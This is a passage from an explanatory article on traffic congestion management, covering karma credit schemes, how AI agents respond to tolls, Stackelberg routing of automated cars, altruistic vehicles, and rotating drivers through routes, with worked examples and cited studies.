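Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one slot every morning and start with 4 credits each. Whoever waits loses 10 points if their trip is urgent and 2 if it is ordinary. On Monday Ana is in a hurry and bids 3, while Ben bids 1. Ana goes first and gives Ben 3 credits, leaving her with 1 and him with 7. On Tuesday Ben has the urgent trip, bids 3 and wins, and both are back at 4. They have taken turns, as drivers do on a narrow street, with the credits recording who owes whom. The person who waits loses 2 points each day. If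 they tossed a coin instead, the average loss would be 6.

At least one experiment has tested karma with people. In *Karma: An Experimental Study* (2024), Elokda, Nax and colleagues had participants compete online for a resource they needed more urgently at some times than at others. The scheme made the group better off even though nobody had practised, and it worked especially well when urgent needs were rare and bidding was simple. The game leaves out much of what would be difficult on a road, such as stopping people from opening a second account.

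The scheme suits people whose urgency varies. A nurse who must be on time for every shift would soon run out of credits, while someone with flexible hours would accumulate them. Letting the nurse buy credits would solve her problem but turn karma back into a toll. Karma also raises no money for buses or trains. Some cities instead ban cars on certain days according to their number plates. This cruder rule ignores urgency, and a family with two cars can often get around it.

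### When an agent pays the toll

An AI agent can respond to a toll as its user would only if it can weigh the toll against the value of her time. A spending limit alone does not let it do this. Suppose all 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads tell their agents to find the fastest route and spend up to $100 a month. With a $10 toll, every agent takes the narrow road for the first ten mornings and the wide one after that. Each trip takes an hour all month, and each user has paid $100 in tolls.

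An agent that does know the value of an hour may respond to the toll more sharply than a person would. New York's drivers already time their trips around the toll, and entries rose only in the hour before the weekday peak rate starts. After 9 p.m. the toll drops by $6.75, which is worth a 20-minute wait to someone who values an hour at $20. Few people would work that out every evening, but an agent could, and thousands of agents might then arrive at the tunnels at 9:00. A toll that fell in small steps would spread out their arrivals.

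A toll may also fail to spread out agents that all assume the same value of time. At the right toll, Pigou's two roads cost such agents the same once their time is counted, so the price gives them no reason to choose one over the other. People would divide between the roads because they differ in income, habit and urgency, but copies of one model might all pick the same road, as they picked the same server.

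It also matters whether the person who chooses the trip pays the charge. The MTA found no shift among trucks around the start and end of the peak, although a large truck saves $16.20 by entering overnight. This may well be because customers set the delivery times. Taxis did not shift either, but their charge is a fixed amount per trip.

A coordinated fleet needs a lower toll per car than independent drivers do, because even a selfish operator already counts the delay its cars cause one another. If 400 of the 1,000 cars on a road belong to one fleet, the operator ignores only the delay to the other 600, so the toll that corrects its choice is 60 percent of an independent driver's. The discount would grow with the fleet's share of traffic, and a city might find that hard to defend to drivers who pay the full toll for causing the same delay.

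## Sending some vehicles the slower way

A toll changes what routes cost but leaves every driver free to choose one. A city could instead decide where the automated cars go and leave human drivers alone. In Stackelberg routing, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a planner assigns routes to the automated cars first, anticipating that human drivers will then take whichever route is quickest for them.

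### The two roads with a planner

In Pigou's two-road example, the wide road always takes an hour. Without a planner, all 1,000 cars take the narrow road, which then takes an hour too.

Suppose 500 of the cars are automated and the planner sends them all over the wide road. The 500 human drivers stay on the narrow road, which now takes half an hour. The average trip takes 0.75 hours, which is the system optimum, but the automated cars' passengers still travel for an hour.

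If only 30 percent of the cars are automated, 700 human drivers remain on the narrow road and need 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. The average is

0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.79 hours

So sending 30 percent of the cars the slower way achieves 84 percent of the possible saving. The first cars to move help most, and the benefit shrinks until the 500th car, which loses as much time as it saves the others.

The passengers are no worse off than before the planner arrived, but the human drivers get the entire gain.

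### SCALE

On a real network, the planner has to predict how human drivers would respond to each possible assignment. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) does this for lane choice at bottlenecks by making the human drivers' equilibrium a constraint in an optimisation problem. Such problems are hard to solve for large networks, so researchers also look for simple rules that come with a guarantee.

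One such rule is SCALE. The planner calculates the best traffic pattern for all cars together, then divides the automated cars among the roads in the same proportions. If 30 percent of the cars on Pigou's roads are automated, SCALE sends 150 of them down each road. The 700 human drivers all choose the narrow road, and the average trip takes 0.87 hours. That is longer than the 0.79 hours from sending all 300 automated cars over the wide road, because SCALE puts half of them on the narrow road, which the human drivers use anyway.

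The advantage of SCALE is that its guarantee covers networks of any shape. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, extended the rule to automated cars that need less road space. For affine delays, their formulas limit the price of anarchy as follows:

| Automated share | Automated cars need the same space | Automated cars need half the space |
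|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row matches the limits for purely selfish routing. When automated cars need less than a quarter of the space, the guarantee holds only at or above a certain share, about 41 percent for cars that need a tenth of the space.

These limits don't promise that SCALE will shorten trips in a particular city.

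### When human drivers take the free space

Pigou's example favors the planner because every human driver is already on the narrow road, so none can switch to it. Suppose instead that 1,500 people drive and the narrow road takes an hour when it carries 1,000 cars. At equilibrium, 1,000 cars take the narrow road, 500 take the wide one, and every trip takes an hour.

If the planner now sends 300 automated cars over the wide road, human drivers fill the space those cars leave on the narrow one. The wide road still carries 500 cars, 300 of them automated, and no trip gets shorter. The planner can shorten trips only once it controls more than 500 cars, a third of all traffic. If it sends 750 over the wide road, the narrow road takes 45 minutes.

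*Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (Li, Brown and Horowitz, 2021) proves that a similar threshold exists where traffic merges onto a highway. Drivers in the outer lane can stay there or move over to avoid the merging cars, and too few move over. Altruistic cars, which take into account the delay they cause others, reduce total delay only if their share of the lane exceeds the share of drivers who would have moved over anyway. In the paper's example, 54 percent of selfish drivers move over, and total delay would be lowest if 60 percent did. Altruistic cars therefore have no effect until they make up more than 54 percent of the lane, and even reaching 60 percent cuts total delay by only about 1 percent.

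### Three outcomes for altruistic cars

In Yi and Wei's model, altruistic cars count the full delay they cause. Yi and Wei assume that delay grows as the same power of traffic on every road, and they derive conditions for three outcomes.

Total travel time falls or stays the same if no route ends up with more human drivers than before. In that case, the automated cars have replaced human drivers without pushing any onto other routes. This condition always holds on networks that consist of parallel roads joined end to end.

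Altruistic cars don't change total travel time if delays grow linearly with traffic and all routes take equally long when empty. A selfish driver compares routes by b + kx, where b is the empty-road time and kx is the delay from traffic. An altruistic car compares them by b + 2kx. If b is the same for every route, both formulas rank the routes identically, so altruistic cars choose the same routes as selfish drivers would.

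**Total time can rise** if altruistic cars move to a slow route that nobody used before. When delays are linear and there are few altruistic cars, the total rises if those cars lose more time than human drivers save after adjusting their routes.

In Braess's network, human drivers can gain nothing. Suppose 8,000 people drive from Start to End, and the link between A and B is open and takes no time to cross. At equilibrium, 3,500 drivers take each of the old routes and 1,000 take the link. Each narrow road carries 4,500 cars and takes 45 minutes, so every trip takes 90 minutes.

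Now add a detour that always takes 120 minutes, and let 800 of the cars be altruistic.

1. An altruistic car on an old route travels for 90 minutes and delays others by 45 minutes in total, which makes 135. The detour costs only 120, so all 800 cars take it.
2. The narrow roads become quicker, and the link becomes more attractive to human drivers, because a trip over the link uses both narrow roads.
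3. The number of drivers on the link rises from 1,000 to 1,800. Each narrow road again carries 4,500 cars, and every human trip again takes 90 minutes.

The 800 altruistic cars each take 30 minutes longer, and nobody has gained. The average trip has risen from 90 minutes to 93. The cars have no reason to return to their old routes, because each one assumes the human drivers won't change theirs, and on that assumption its return would still add 135 minutes to the total travel time of all drivers.

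Yi and Wei's own example of harm is much milder. They added a direct road to a version of Braess's network, and total travel time rose as the share of altruistic cars grew, until that share reached about 5 percent. The increase was less than 0.1 percent, according to their delay formulas. With a different direct road, total travel time fell overall as the altruistic share grew.

Other work suggests that bad cases are hard to rule out. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studied series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The worst-case harm peaked when exactly half the traffic was altruistic, and it could exceed the harm when everyone was selfish. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) found that altruists always help on such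 networks if every driver can use every route and no part of the network behaves like Braess's network.

### Why central control may not help

In the model of Yi and Wei, a central controller would not avoid the mistake on the detour. It also takes human routes as given, and the equilibrium stays the same. Each separate altruistic car already counts the delay it causes everyone, including other altruistic cars, so when none of them can lower the total by moving, the controller can't lower it by moving one car either. Moving many cars at once would not help, because with convex delay curves, a pattern that no small change can improve is the best overall.

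A Stackelberg planner predicts how human drivers will react to the routes it assigns. It would foresee that they would fill the narrow roads again, so it would keep the 800 cars off the detour. If its predictions are good, in theory it can't do worse than the separate cars, since it could always assign the routes they would have chosen.

### Paying passengers to take longer

So far the planner has told the automated cars where to go. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues suggest that passengers might accept slower routes in exchange for cheaper rides. Their example has three routes across Los Angeles. Without traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway 30 and Laurel Canyon 35.

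If all drivers are selfish and some have to use the freeway, Coldwater fills until it also takes 30 minutes. If some passengers accept a trip 20 percent longer than the quickest one, the planner can send them over the freeway and keep Coldwater free-flowing at 25 minutes. This works as long as Coldwater has room for all the human drivers. The trip still takes the freeway passengers 30 minutes.

In a traffic simulation, the average trip with such passengers was a quarter as long as at the worst selfish equilibrium. Reaching a better selfish equilibrium, which required no sacrifice, was enough to halve the average trip.

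Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, worked out how a ride service could set the prices. The service offers every customer the same list of routes, each with a travel time and a price. It asks customers a series of questions to learn how they trade time against money, then picks prices that keep traffic moving and still earn a minimum profit.

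The researchers tested this with 21 people, who each answered 40 questions and then chose a route or a walk in five imaginary networks. They fed those choices into their traffic model. In three networks, average trips were 44 to 50 percent shorter than in the best selfish equilibrium for the same number of cars; in the other two, they were 4 to 5 percent shorter. In the network with short trips, far more people than expected preferred to walk, and the service earned about a third of the predicted profit.

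Nobody in the study spent extra time in a car. The model also leaves out the important alternative of driving oneself, since customers who decline a ride can only walk. On Pigou's roads with 500 automated cars, a passenger who drove her own car would get there in 30 minutes instead of 60. If she values an hour at $20, the service has to make the slow ride $10 cheaper to keep her.

### Taking turns on the slow road

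If every car belongs to the scheme, passengers can take turns on the slow road. On Pigou's roads, 500 cars take the narrow road on Monday and the other 500 take the wide one. On Tuesday they swap. This minimizes total travel time on both days, and everyone averages 45 minutes over the two days, compared with 60 when all drivers are selfish.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) call such a rotation a Wardropian cycle and prove, in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, that one always exists for people who share a start and a destination. The planner makes a list of places on the routes, one for each driver, and every driver moves down the list by one place a day. After as many days as there are drivers, every driver has used each route as many times as every other driver has.

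Rotating drivers through the routes one place a day could take years, but they can move several places at a time if the numbers of cars on the routes share a divisor greater than 1. With 500 cars on each of two roads, drivers move 500 places a day and finish in two days. With 501 and 499, a perfect rotation takes 1,000 days because the numbers share no such divisor. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule: each day, the people who have lost the most time so far get the fastest routes. This rarely makes everyone's lost time exactly equal, but it gets close quickly.

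In a model of Barcelona with 2,078 start-destination pairs, half the exact cycles took 11 days or less, 5 percent took more than 90 days, and the longest took 777. With the simpler rule, a measure of inequality based on squared time differences fell to about 7 percent of its initial value in ten days. The paper's reported saving in total travel time is 3 percent, or 670 hours a day, but the figures in its table work out to about 2 percent and 490 hours.

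Rotation can't help everyone. For 17.5 percent of the pairs, the average trip was longer at the system optimum than at the selfish equilibrium, so people making those trips lose time on average even if they take turns fairly among themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest adding a rule that no pair may end up worse off, but they leave a practical method for calculating such a pattern to later work. They doubt that compensation would satisfy people who lose every day.

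### Why would anyone comply?

A member of a cycle can gain by leaving it if the others stay. On Pigou's roads, she can take the narrow road every day and average 30 minutes instead of 45. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that nobody has an incentive to leave, since members travel faster than they would if everyone were selfish, but one person leaving doesn't make everyone else selfish.

The table shows what happens as more people do this, if the planner keeps the total as low as it can with the cars that remain:

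| Share outside the scheme | Outsiders' trip | Members' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 30 min | 45 min |
| 20% | 30 min | 48.8 min |
| 40% | 30 min | 55 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 60 min |
| 70% | 42 min | 60 min |

At every stage it is better to be outside the scheme, although everyone prefers that others stay in. Once half the cars are outside, members no longer get turns on the narrow road, so rotation can't balance the burden between them and the human drivers. Hoffmann and colleagues list mixed traffic of members and non-members as an open question.

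The paper acknowledges that a member could save time by breaking the rules for a day, and it mentions expulsion as a possible penalty. On these roads, expulsion would benefit the driver, who could then use the narrow road every morning. In Barcelona, the temptation to break the rules would usually be small, since the fastest and slowest routes differed by less than a minute for 80 percent of the pairs.

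A company faces the same problem with its customers. A fleet that takes the slow road for the public's benefit pushes them towards driving themselves, as the altruistic fleet at the river crossing would have done. In their work on market share, Jamróz and colleagues define an equilibrium in which nobody wants to switch between riding with a fleet and driving. Passengers who can work or sleep on the way may mind the extra time less, but a rival can still offer them a quicker ride.

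Suppose two companies have 250 cars each and share Pigou's roads with 500 human drivers. If both companies follow the planner, their passengers travel for 60 minutes and human drivers for 30. If one company puts its cars on the narrow road instead, that road takes 45 minutes. That company's passengers save 15 minutes, human drivers lose 15, and the other company's passengers still need an hour. Bıyık and colleagues show how a planner could account for automated cars it doesn't control, but their method assumes those cars are routed selfishly and gives their owners no reason to cooperate.

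A city could require every company to comply, but the companies' customers could still drive themselves. If the passengers value their time at $20 an hour, someone would have to pay them $5,000 a morning to keep all 500. The human drivers gain exactly that much from their shorter trips. The city could collect the money with a $10 toll on the narrow road, but drivers would then have no reason to prefer it, and the city might not need to assign routes at all.
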